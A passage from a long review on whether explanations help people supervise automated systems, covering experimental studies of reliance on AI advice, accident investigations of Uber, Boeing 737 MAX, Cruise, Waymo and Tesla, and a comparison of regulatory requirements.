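| Correct intervention | The share of errors that people correct | People may intervene constantly, including when the system is right |

Measuring whether people intervene correctly requires counting both the errors they prevent and the correct actions they interrupt. A driver who grabbed the wheel every minute would prevent many of the car's errors but would also interrupt a lot of good driving. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. Appropriate reliance means telling correct advice from incorrect advice and acting accordingly.

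### Liking and trust

In an early driving experiment, *Why did my car just do that?*, Koo, Kwac and colleagues (2014) put 64 students in a simulator where the car braked automatically for hazards such as jaywalkers. Before it braked, some drivers heard what it was about to do ("Car is braking"), some heard why ("Obstacle ahead"), some heard both and some heard nothing. Drivers who heard both drove most safely. They ran over the edge of the road 1.06 times on average, compared with 2.81 times for those who heard only what the car was doing. But they also had the most negative feelings about the drive, while the reason alone was the most popular message.

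Koo and colleagues suggest that the message "Car is braking" made drivers passive, as if the car had taken over the steering too. The result is weaker than its fame suggests, because they found a significant effect on only one of six measures of safe driving, which included collisions and missed stop signs. With six unrelated measures and the usual 5% threshold, there is about a one in four chance of at least one false positive. The car also braked only for real hazards, so the drivers never had an error to catch.

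In *What Did My Car Say?*, Kaufman, Broukhim and colleagues (2024) studied wrong explanations by showing 232 people short videos of simulated drives in which the car always drove well. Each person watched nine drives three times, each time with a different explanation. One explanation was correct, such as "Braking, a pedestrian is crossing the road". Another gave the right action but the wrong reason, with a cyclist in place of the pedestrian. In the third, both were wrong, and the car announced that it was merging right while it was slowing down.

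On a scale from 0 to 10, people's confidence in the car's driving averaged 5.16 with correct explanations, 3.68 when the reason was wrong and 2.84 when both the reason and the announced action were wrong. The share who would rather rely on the car than take control fell from about 37% to 24% and then 16%. Confidence fell further when the wrongly announced action would have caused an accident.

Kaufman and colleagues were surprised that people rated the driving lower when only the explanation had changed. Whether this was a mistake depends on whether the explanation faithfully described how the car made its decision, which a passenger can't tell. If the car had mistaken the pedestrian for a cyclist, its perception was faulty and people had good reason to worry about how it would drive elsewhere. If a separate program wrote the explanation after the car had decided, the error was not evidence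 about the driving.

The experiment shows that people can spot a false explanation when they can check it against what they see. The participants could all see the road, and most adults can recognize a cyclist without special training. Kaufman and colleagues contrast this with earlier work by Cabitza and colleagues, in which non-experts tended to miss errors in explanations and believe the system anyway. But Kaufman's participants only gave ratings, and because the car never drove badly, they had no need to take control.

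### Seeing what the car has missed

Helping drivers when the car fails without warning is a more demanding test of a display. In *From Awareness to Intent*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) tested 48 drivers in a moving-base simulator. The car was partially automated, so the driver had to watch the road throughout. Each driver met six silent failures, in which the car did not respond to a hazard and gave no alarm. The hazards included roadworks and a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked vehicle.

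The researchers projected information onto the driver's view of the road. One group saw coloured boxes around everything the car had detected. Another saw a green line showing the car's planned path over the next three to five seconds. The remaining drivers saw either both displays or neither. During a failure, the hazard had no box around it or the green line ran straight through it, but drivers had to notice this clue themselves.

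The boxes raised drivers' ratings of their own awareness by 0.61 points on a scale up to 7. Adding the planned path to the boxes lowered awareness, perhaps because it cluttered the view. The planned path mainly affected trust. Trust was about 16 points higher with the path alone and 21 points higher with both displays than with no display, where ratings ranged from 0 to 91.

This is worrying because the drivers gave these ratings after events in which the car was failing. A planned path that ran through a pedestrian should have reduced their trust. Drivers may have found it reassuring to see any plan at all, or they may have been rating how openly the car showed its intentions rather than how well it drove. Researchers who measured only trust would have judged the planned path the better display, even though the boxes did better on awareness.

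*With a Little Help From My Car* (2026) reports that showing drivers what an automated car perceives led them to switch off the automation less often, without slowing their response when they had to take over. This is an improvement if they had been switching it off needlessly, but a sign of overtrust if some of those interruptions had prevented accidents. To distinguish the two, a study also has to determine what the car would have done if the driver had not intervened.

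### Taking over

In Wang and colleagues' experiment, drivers took over in 186 of 218 recorded failures (about 85%). The average margin was only about 1.1 seconds. The type of display did not significantly affect how often drivers succeeded, but daylight and a clear view of the hazard made a large difference.

Wang and colleagues then used a statistical model to test whether the displays had an indirect effect through awareness. Displays raised awareness, and drivers with higher awareness took over more often, so the model estimated a positive indirect effect for all three displays. This is plausible, but drivers rated their awareness after each event. Someone who has just avoided a pedestrian is more likely to feel that they were aware of the situation than someone who has just hit one. Some of the higher awareness ratings may therefore be a result of success rather than a cause of it.

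The lack of a direct effect isn't strong evidence that the displays are useless. With 12 drivers per display, the experiment had only a 43% chance of detecting a medium-sized effect. The drivers had also practised on a silent failure before facing six more in a single session. On ordinary commutes, such failures may be months apart, so a display could help far more, but drivers would also have far more time to stop looking at it.

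Explanations may improve how smoothly drivers take over from an automated car more than how quickly they do so. *Effect of Explanatory Interfaces on Safety and Trust* (2026) describes a simulator study of 64 drivers in a car with a higher level of automation, which normally asks the driver to take over when it reaches its limits. Drivers with an explanatory display didn't take over significantly faster than those with a basic one, but once they had control, their steering varied 58% less and their sideways speed 46% less. Their trust was also much higher. Smoother takeovers improve safety because a driver who swerves can cause a new accident. However, this benefit comes only after the driver has recognised the need to act, and in this kind of car the system is mostly responsible for detecting that need.

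Researchers have studied remote assistants less. In *Guiding, not Driving* (2025), 14 people, most with extensive experience operating ground vehicles remotely, evaluated an interface for guiding automated vehicles by command. A usability study like this can reveal confusing commands, but to measure how often assistants approve dangerous plans, researchers would have to include such plans in the test.

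Air traffic controllers usually have more time than drivers, but they may reject safe advice because they would have separated the aircraft differently. Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2016) recorded how 16 controllers resolved a set of conflicts, then later showed each of them either their own solution or a colleague's, presented as advice from a computer. Controllers accepted their own solutions more often and responded to them faster. The European MAHALO project (2020–2022) built on this by training software on individual controllers' solutions and varying how much of the software's reasoning appeared on the screen.

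Advice in the controller's own style removes one reason for rejecting good advice, so it reduces disuse. It could also make errors harder to catch. A controller is unlikely to question a plan they would have made themselves, and software that learns from one person may learn that person's blind spots.

### When the advice is wrong

Medicine has better evidence on how people respond to wrong advice, because researchers can give many clinicians the same case and know the right answer. Some medical studies still include only correct advice. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports that explanations made clinicians more accurate, but the advice was correct in every case, so a clinician who always followed it would have had a perfect score.

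The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heat map. The gain with the heat map was about seven more correct answers out of 875, which could easily be chance. Since the surgeons saw the three versions in that order, the gain might also come from having more time with the scan.

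Jabbour and colleagues (2023, *JAMA*) tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a faulty model's errors. They gave 457 US hospital clinicians written cases and chest X-rays of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked them to identify the cause. Some of the AI predictions they saw came from a model deliberately biased, for example, to favour pneumonia in patients aged 80 or over. The explanations were heat maps of the X-rays, which for the biased model highlighted areas irrelevant to the diagnosis.

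| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy from 73.0% without AI |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps should have made the fault noticeable, but showing them to clinicians recovered only about a fifth of the lost accuracy, and that difference was not statistically significant. Clinicians may not have known what a sensible heat map looks like, or may not have looked closely. Either way, readers can miss evidence of an error that an explanation contains. In a safety case, an assessor who sees the fault in the heat maps might wrongly assume that clinicians will notice it too.

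*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) measures separately how often people follow an AI's correct advice and how often they override its wrong advice. When the advice was right, explanations raised the share of people who followed it from 69.9% to 74.6%. When it was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The explanations mainly made people more willing to follow the advice, and the paper cautions against concluding that they helped people tell good advice from bad.

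Even so, the combined score for appropriate reliance went up. With these figures, it would do so whenever the advice was right more than about a third of the time, because the gain on correct advice outweighs the loss on wrong advice. That is a fair result for an everyday task, but in a safety-critical one a single accepted error may do far more harm than a hundred needless checks, so the score can improve while the system becomes more dangerous.

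Researchers can test whether the content of an explanation matters by replacing it with nonsense. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, researchers did this for ten cases. They shuffled the reasons for a recommended insulin dose, had experts check that none of the results was plausible, and gave them to clinicians without saying that they were false. If clinicians feel as confident with shuffled reasons as with real ones, their confidence comes from being given a reason, not from its content. Driving studies could use the same control, which was missing from the online studies of CW-Net.

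### The average across experiments

Two recent analyses combine many such experiments. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, pooled studies in which people chose between fixed options. "XAI" stands for explainable AI. AI advice with explanations improved performance by 0.52 standard deviations compared with no help. The improvement was only 0.09 compared with the same kind of advice without explanations, based on 7,706 participants. This means that a randomly chosen person who received explanations would do better than a randomly chosen person who received only the advice about 52.5% of the time.

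The true effect may be even smaller. Explanations improved performance by 0.28 standard deviations in the studies with the highest risk of bias, but by only 0.05 in those with the lowest risk, which is not significantly different from zero. Haag also found no significant difference between explanations that ranked the inputs, described what would have changed the answer, or showed similar examples.

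Accuracy in these studies counts both correct acceptance and correct rejection, so Haag's average can't show whether explanations help people catch errors. The average does make a large general benefit unlikely. The effects also varied between studies, and Haag suggests that they depend on how well the explanation fits the task.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) offer a more hopeful interpretation in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*. They reanalysed 74 studies from a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, and that explanations made no difference. Berger and colleagues found that participants learned whether their answers were right in only ten of the studies. A typical participant did about 30 tasks in one session, with no practice or feedback, and so had no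 way of learning when the AI was unreliable.

When people had explanations but no feedback, the team did 0.31 standard deviations worse than its better member, and when they had both, it did 0.30 better. The second figure rests on only 24 results, and its margin of error includes zero. None of the studies compared feedback with no feedback directly, so those that gave feedback may have differed in other ways. Still, it makes sense that feedback would help, because a stated reason is much more useful once a person has seen which reasons tend to accompany wrong answers.

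Operators of autonomous systems often get poor feedback. If an assistant approves a car's plan and no accident follows, the plan may have been safe, or it may have been unsafe and happened not to cause an accident. A company could improve this feedback by adding plans it knows are bad to the assistants' queue and telling them afterwards which ones they missed. Airports do something similar when they insert images of weapons into X-ray scans of real luggage. Assistants would also see errors more often, which should help them stay vigilant, and the company could measure how often they miss errors.

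### When explanations do help

An explanation is most useful when checking it takes less effort than doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) gave people mazes to solve with the help of an AI that was sometimes wrong. People accepted fewer wrong answers when the mazes were hard and the explanation made the AI's answer easy to check. Explanations made little difference on easy mazes, which people could easily solve themselves.

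This may explain why heat maps do so badly in medicine. A clinician who sees a bright patch on an X-ray still has to decide whether it shows pneumonia, which is the original task. A driver can check the explanation "approaching stopped vehicle" with one glance at the road. A drawn path is also easy to check, at least when it is the only thing on the screen.

Bloomfield and Rushby point out that some outputs can be checked without understanding how the AI produced them. For example, a loan system might explain a refusal by stating that it would have approved the application if the customer had earned $5,000 more. A separate program, or guard, can compare this with the lender's policy and reject the decision if they conflict. Likewise, an established simulator can test a design or a schedule. Where such a check exists, a guard is usually a better choice than a tired supervisor. Bloomfield and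 Rushby warn that developers can manipulate explanations like the loan system's, so the check has to cover the decision itself.

Information about a system's uncertainty can help people decide what to check. An assistant can't examine 100 requests equally closely, but could examine the five with the lowest confidence ratings from the software. Berger and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Rieger and colleagues in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved joint performance on a control task. However, Vaccaro and colleagues found no general benefit from displaying the AI's confidence. The display also fails in the worst cases, when the software is confident but wrong, because it draws people's attention away from the error.

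People also need time and must be looking in the right direction. In the silent failures that Wang and colleagues staged, the hazard or some sign of it came into view 8 to 15 seconds before the danger. That is enough time to notice a missing box, but hardly enough to read a paragraph and then look for what it describes. A remote assistant helping a stationary car has more time, if the car has stopped somewhere safe.

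Rakotonirainy, Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Explainability in Automated Driving*, propose tracking the driver's eyes to decide whether a car should explain its actions. If the car slows for a pedestrian the driver has already seen, an explanation only adds to the driver's workload. If the driver has not seen the pedestrian, an explanation could prevent them from overriding the brakes. Experienced drivers may need only a short cue, while novices may need more. The framework is still a proposal, and its weakness is that a person can look straight at something without noticing it.

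### Correcting a mistaken picture

Rakotonirainy and colleagues recognise this weakness and distinguish failing to see an object from failing to understand it. A driver may stare at a mattress on a motorway without working out what it is or why the car is swerving. Pointing at the mattress would not help, because the driver needs to know how it will affect what the car does next.

Bloomfield and Rushby argue that a useful explanation has to start from what the listener believes. They say a description of the system's own workings isn't enough, because people interpret it using their existing picture of the situation, which may be wrong. Psychologists call the ability to represent another person's beliefs a theory of mind.

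In the Kegworth crash of January 1989, a fan blade broke in the left engine of a British Midland Boeing 737-400, and smoke entered the cabin. On the earlier 737s that the pilots knew, the cabin air supply was associated with the right engine, so they took the smoke as a sign that the right engine had failed, although several instruments correctly showed that the fault was in the left. They shut down the right engine and relied on the damaged one, which then failed, and forty-seven people died.

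The pilots already had accurate information, so another accurate display might have changed nothing. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, an AI co-pilot would have had to diagnose the pilots' mistake as well as the engine fault, and direct them to the instruments that showed they were wrong. The message "left engine vibrating" repeats what a dial already shows, whereas "You have shut down the right engine, but the vibration is in the left; on this model, cabin smoke does not point to the right engine" addresses the reason for the error. Similarly, a remote assistant looking at the tarpaulin would need to know that there may be no road under it, rather than how likely it is to be plastic.

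Doing this reliably is much harder than generating a reason. The system has to infer what a person believes from what they look at and do, and if it infers wrongly, it may distract them or talk them out of a correct belief. Its own information also has to be correct. At Kegworth, the instruments were correct and the people were mistaken. In a silent failure, the system is wrong, and a car that has not detected a pedestrian can't alert the driver to one. It can at most show what it has detected, as the boxes did in Wang and colleagues' simulator, and leave the driver to find what is missing.

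## What do accident investigations show?

Unlike experimenters, who choose the machine's mistake in advance, accident investigators have to work out what the automation detected, what information it gave people and when, and which control was missing. It is harder to establish whether an explanation would have changed the outcome, because people who know how an accident ended tend to exaggerate what those involved could have foreseen. Appicharla (2024) warns of this hindsight bias in *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison* and adds that studies of accidents are limited by what the original investigators could obtain.

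### Uber's test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving software, and it was travelling at about 44 mph with a safety driver at the wheel. Its sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The NTSB used the car's recordings to reconstruct what happened next.

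| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | None |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | None |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | None |
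| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Suppresses braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently |

Each time the software changed its classification of the object, it discarded its record of where the object had been. Without that record it couldn't tell how the object was moving, so it usually treated the object as stationary. When a classification lasted a moment, the software predicted that the vehicle or bicycle would continue along its lane. It never predicted that someone was crossing the road. Uber had not designed it to allow for jaywalkers, and it never classified Herzberg as a pedestrian.

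Uber's engineers added the one-second delay because they were worried that false alarms would make the car brake hard unnecessarily. In an emergency, the software held off braking while it checked the hazard or the safety driver took over, but it didn't alert the driver when the delay began. If the car could no longer avoid a crash within its braking limits, it was designed to sound an alert and slow gradually rather than brake hard to reduce the severity of the crash.

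Braking at the start of that second could have made a large difference. The car was about 22 metres from Herzberg when the delay began, based on the recorded speeds. Police calculated that it could brake at 0.92 g on that road, enough to stop it from 43 mph in about 21 metres. If the brakes had taken 0.3 seconds to respond, the car might still have hit her, but at about 20 mph instead of 39.

The safety driver was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash, and last looked back up at the road only about a second before impact. A tablet on the dashboard showed her the route and the car's own movement, but its alert came far too late for her to prevent the crash.

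For most of the 5.6 seconds before impact, a faithful explanation would have reassured the operator, because the software classified the object as a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane, out of the car's path. A warning 1.2 seconds before impact would have left her hardly any time to look up, understand and brake. The changing classification would have been the most useful thing to report. If the car had announced "unidentified object ahead" three seconds before impact, she might have looked up in time. But Uber's cars had driven that route about 50,000 times, and the NTSB's account doesn't establish how often classifications had changed harmlessly. If the same message had sounded every few minutes, she would probably have learned to ignore it.

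The car already contained a guard, Volvo's own emergency braking system, which Uber's software switched off whenever it was driving the car. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. Its system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo was testing its own system and assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, so the real system might have done less well. Uber couldn't simply have left the system on, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to prioritize conflicting commands. Uber would have had to solve those problems or build its own guard.

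Uber's supervision of its drivers also had gaps. Less than five months before the crash, it had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, according to Fortune (2019). A camera recorded the driver, but the NTSB found that managers rarely used such recordings to check whether drivers were paying attention. On the night of the crash, the driver was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. A real-time alarm linked to the camera could have detected her inattention many minutes before Herzberg stepped into the road, without any explanation of the driving software.

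### What the recordings could and couldn't explain

The recordings also contradicted the safety driver's explanation. She told investigators that she had been using the tablet just before the crash, but its log showed that she hadn't touched it for 19 minutes.

Investigators did not find out why the classification kept changing. In *From Nobel Prize(s) to Safety Risk Management*, Appicharla (2025) criticizes the NTSB for not examining the learning algorithms or asking Uber whether the training data had gaps. This omission matters if the aim is to understand the network, but Uber could make the most important repairs without knowing the answer. It changed the software to keep an object's history when the classification changes, and to brake hard even when braking can only make a crash less severe. Uber told the NTSB that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before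 the impact, although this was the company's own test on a crash its engineers already understood.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the safety driver's failure to monitor the road and the system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight as contributing factors. A CAST analysis starts from the loss and works up through everyone who had some control over it, so it would also need to explain the driver's inattention. Appicharla reports that Stanton and colleagues compared several accident analysis methods in 2019, including STAMP, and that Macrae (2022) traced the crash to linked failures in design, management, testing and regulation. Appicharla uses two older methods instead, and puts much of the blame on biased judgements by the system's designers.

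These analyses differ from the NTSB's more in emphasis than in substance. The NTSB looked well beyond the driver, making recommendations to Uber, the state of Arizona and the federal car-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). But a reader who sees only the probable cause might conclude that a more attentive driver would have solved the problem, even though the design depended on the driver noticing an emergency within a second, without a warning from the car.

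### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people, even though their pilots were paying full attention. Both aircraft had a new function called MCAS, which pushed the nose down if the aircraft seemed close to stalling, based on the angle at which the air met the wing. Each aircraft had two sensors for this angle, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight.

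According to the final report by Indonesia's accident investigators (2019), the angle sensor feeding MCAS on Lion Air Flight 610 read about 21 degrees too high. MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. The captain countered it more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer, who couldn't hold the aircraft up. The pilots had warnings of a stall and of disagreement in their speed and altitude readings, but they had no indication that MCAS was acting, and their manuals didn't describe it. Boeing intended every 737 MAX to display a message when its two angle sensors disagreed, but because of a software error, the message worked only on aircraft with an optional display, which this one lacked.

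An explanation might have saved Lion Air Flight 610. The evening before, the same aircraft had developed the same fault with a different crew, who had an extra pilot in the cockpit. They switched off the electric motor that MCAS was using to move the tail, and flew on to Jakarta. They didn't know about MCAS either, so pilots could survive the fault without knowing its cause if they recognised the symptom and remembered the right switches. A message that named the symptom and the switches would have made survival much more likely.

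The second crash is evidence that an explanation may achieve little if the design stays the same. After the first, Boeing and the US Federal Aviation Administration told airlines what a false angle reading could do and which switches to use. The pilots of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 used them, but by then the aircraft was flying so fast that they couldn't turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air. They appear to have switched the motor back on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. US and French investigators thought that Ethiopia's final report (2022) paid too little attention to the crew's actions, such as leaving the engines at high thrust.

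That criticism is fair, but Boeing's design demanded a lot of any crew. Boeing's safety assessment assumed that pilots would respond to a false activation within about four seconds. A US House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of the company's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012 and considered the result catastrophic.

The redesigned MCAS compares the two angle-of-attack sensors and does nothing if they differ by 5.5 degrees or more. It acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it with the control column. Pilots now learn about MCAS too, but the design changes protect even a crew who have forgotten what they learned.

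### Cruise in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then moved towards the kerb, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate its response and the engineering firm Exponent to examine the technical causes, and published their findings in January 2024.

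Exponent found that the software had detected a collision but misclassified it as a side impact. The software was designed to clear the road after a side impact, so the car pulled over. One of the car's cameras captured the pedestrian's legs, but the software did not track them.

Pulling over is reasonable after a minor side impact, since a stationary car may cause another crash. The error was in the process model, the software's representation of what had happened. The missing control was a rule against moving after a collision until the car had accounted for everyone it was tracking nearby. Bloomfield and Rushby's advice to investigate when an object vanishes unexpectedly would also apply here.

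The car had no one inside and could pull over without a remote assistant's permission. If it had sent a faithful explanation, such as "side impact, pulling over", an assistant with a clear view of the street might have seen the mistake, but the car would already have been moving. The explanation could have prevented the dragging only if the car had also had to wait for the assistant's answer.

When Cruise staff met regulators and city officials the day after the crash, more than 100 employees already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel. The staff played or tried to play a video of the whole event, but connection problems interrupted some of the showings, and nobody mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise also left it out of its first written report to NHTSA, and later admitted to submitting a false report. The car's data were good enough to establish what had happened, but regulators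 at first had to rely on Cruise's account, which was unfaithful because it omitted the dragging.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

US drivers must generally stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars began driving on too soon after stopping for such buses. In one case in Austin, Texas, a student was crossing the street when a car did this, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

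Waymo explained the cause in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The software had long included a feature to keep the car from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how it predicted what other road users would do. With the new predictions, a car waiting for a school bus could calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on to clear the road. Both features had sensible purposes, but their interaction was dangerous, which is the kind of accident cause that STAMP emphasises.

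The Waymo car in the incident that led NHTSA to open an investigation in October 2025 had no safety driver, so no one could have acted on a live explanation. The useful explanation came later, when Waymo's engineers noticed that the cars were passing school buses more often and traced the behaviour to its cause. They began to install a fix on 5 November, about six weeks after the first known event, and had updated every affected car by 17 November. Waymo filed the recall in December.

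Another incident followed on 12 January 2026, when a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and prompted a remote assistant to confirm whether it was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No" and the car drove past. According to the NTSB's preliminary account, five other vehicles also passed the bus, four of them before the assistant replied. The assistant may have taken this traffic as a sign that the bus wasn't loading, but investigators have not yet said why the answer was wrong.

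In the recall report, the software's own calculation set the car moving again, whereas in January a wrong answer did. Waymo may therefore have explained the first fault accurately and repaired it successfully without addressing the second. Another Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Austin on 25 March, and Talk1370 reports that the NTSB added this event to its investigation.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry, covering 2,895 vehicles, into whether Waymo's 2025 fix was adequate. It said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished the update. This is worrying, but the fix may still have reduced the rate of incidents, because the faulty release was in wide use for only about two months and the later incidents may come from a longer period with more driving. Outsiders can't calculate the rate because NHTSA treats the total number of incidents as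 confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Waymo says that it has received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). But a violation leads to a citation only if someone records it and issues a ticket, so citations are only a rough guide to the number of incidents.

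### The remote assistant's answer

The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey found that half of Waymo's remote assistants work overseas and need only a local driving licence. Waymo was the only one of the seven companies surveyed to use overseas assistants. The senator's office asked whether the assistant in the January case had a US licence, and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information.

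Neither overseas staffing nor a short delay seems a likely explanation. The NTSB had already reported that the assistant was in Novi, Michigan, and a delay of a fraction of a second matters little when a car is waiting beside a bus that has stopped to load children. Overseas staffing may still be a risk, but this case isn't evidence for it.

The car's request called for a yes or no answer, and the NTSB's account doesn't indicate whether the request also showed what had led the software to flag a possible school bus. If the screen had highlighted the flashing lights and the extended stop arms, the assistant might have answered correctly. This is one of the better cases for a live explanation, because the car was stationary and could wait.

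A safeguard against a single wrong answer would have been more dependable. For example, the car could have waited until the lights stopped flashing or a second assistant agreed. The extra caution is justified because waiting too long for a parked bus delays the car by a few minutes, while driving past one that is loading may kill a child. The software's ability to reject bad advice didn't help here because the wrong answer was about the thing the car had asked the assistant to judge.

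Investigators may eventually establish what the assistant saw. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. As of November 2026, the NTSB had not announced a probable cause.

### Two Teslas that stopped on motorways

In October 2025, two Tesla Model 3 cars stopped in live motorway lanes in the United States, and other vehicles hit them. Both Tesla drivers died. In the first crash, in Florida at about 9:25 pm, a lorry knocked the car into another lorry. In the second, in Arizona just after 3 am, a pickup truck hit the car from behind. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes how the news site Electrek matched the crashes to reports that Tesla had filed with the US regulator. In both reports, Tesla recorded the car as stationary and its driver assistance system as verified to be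 engaged.

The public versions of the reports don't explain why the cars stopped. Tesla withheld the description of each crash, the software version and the information about where the system was designed to operate, saying they were confidential business information.

The software might have braked for an obstacle that wasn't there, which would be a perception fault. Or a driver might have fallen asleep or become ill, and the car might have stopped because nobody responded to its warnings. In that case, stopping might have been the intended response, and the car would have lacked a way to reach the hard shoulder. Each possibility calls for a different repair. An explanation might have helped a driver who was awake, but it would have been useless to one who was unconscious.

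The regulator may know more than the public, since only the published version of a report is redacted. But other manufacturers, independent researchers and drivers of similar cars can't learn from a redacted cause. The two crashes are evidence that driver assistance can be engaged in a car that has stopped in a dangerous place, but the public record of them provides no evidence for or against live explanations.

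### Explanations for operators and for investigators

A safety driver or pilot needs an explanation within seconds, and it has to indicate what to do. Investigators can spend months working out an explanation, but they need complete records, preferably without the company being able to choose which ones they see.

| Case | What a person learned in time to act | Main missing control | Could a live explanation have helped? |
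|---|---|---|---|
| Uber, 2018 | Nothing | Emergency braking, and monitoring of the driver's attention | Possibly, if it had come about three seconds before impact |
| Lion Air, 2018 | Several warnings, but not the cause | Comparison of the two sensors | Probably |
| Ethiopian Airlines, 2019 | Warnings, plus earlier guidance on the fault | Comparison of the two sensors | Less likely, since the crew already had some of the information |
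| Cruise, 2023 | Nothing that could stop the car moving | A rule against moving before locating the pedestrian | Only if the car had waited for approval |
| Waymo, autumn 2025 | Nothing | A rule to stay stopped for the bus | No, because nobody was supervising |
| Waymo, January 2026 | A yes-or-no question | A safeguard against one wrong answer | Plausibly |
| Tesla, 2025 | Not public | Not public | Unknown |

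The Lion Air crash is the best evidence for live explanations, because the pilots were alert, had several minutes, and were within reach of switches that could have stopped MCAS. The January school bus case has some of the same features, though its cause has not yet been determined. In the Uber case, a message would have had to reach a distracted driver very early, using information that the software was misinterpreting.

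The evidence for explanations after the event is stronger. Recordings revealed that Uber's system had suppressed braking for one second and that Cruise's had misread a collision, and Waymo's analysis found that two of its features conflicted. These findings led to specific repairs, mostly without anyone explaining how a neural network had reached its output. They also depended on companies to provide and interpret the data, which can go wrong even when the recordings are good, as the Cruise case shows.

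These cases can't show how often live explanations prevent accidents, because investigators rarely study journeys that ended safely. The Lion Air flight on the evening before the crash is an exception. Its crew survived by using the right switches, but according to the Indonesian report, they didn't record this or the continuous stall warning in the maintenance log. Engineers worked on the faults the crew had listed and returned the aircraft to service, and the next crew took off without knowing that the switches had saved the previous flight.

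## Do regulators demand explanations, evidence of safety, or both?

Most transport regulators demand evidence of safety. When they also demand explanations, they usually require them from the company rather than the machine. A manufacturer may have to explain to an authority why its car is safe enough to sell, or what happened in a crash, but few rules require the car to give a reason for braking. European proposals for aviation come closest to requiring explanations from the system itself. The EU's AI Act contains similar duties, but most of them don't apply directly to vehicles or aircraft.

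The table compares the main rules as they stood in December 2026.

| Rules | Status | Who receives an explanation | Of what, and when | Other evidence of safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EASA's aviation approach | Guidance and proposals | Pilots and controllers | The system's outputs, during use | Safety assessment, and checks on data, training and testing |
| | | Engineers, authorities and investigators | How the model works, before approval and after incidents | |
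| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main duties start in December 2027 or August 2028 | Organisations that use the system, and their supervisors | Its limits and how to interpret its outputs, before and during use | Risk management, data quality, accuracy and robustness |
| UN rules on automated driving | Adopted in June 2026 | Authorities | The safety argument before approval, and incidents afterwards | Audited safety management, a safety case and tests |
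| | | Users | Whether the system is on, during use | |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act 2024 | Law, with full operation planned for 2027 | Authorities and inspectors | Safety information, before approval and after incidents | A test of safe and legal driving |
| US federal rules | Crash reporting up for renewal in 2026 | The federal regulator | Certain crashes, soon afterwards | The maker's own certification |
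| IMO code for autonomous ships | Voluntary since July 2026 | The master and remote operators, by implication | What the ship is doing, during the voyage | Risk assessment and design approval |
| IEEE 7001 | Voluntary standard | Five groups | Depends on the level chosen | None |

### Aviation

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has the most detailed approach to explanations. In Issue 2 of its concept paper on machine learning (2024), EASA describes explainability as giving people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, with suitable detail and timing. A fluent but invented explanation would not meet this definition because it isn't reliable.

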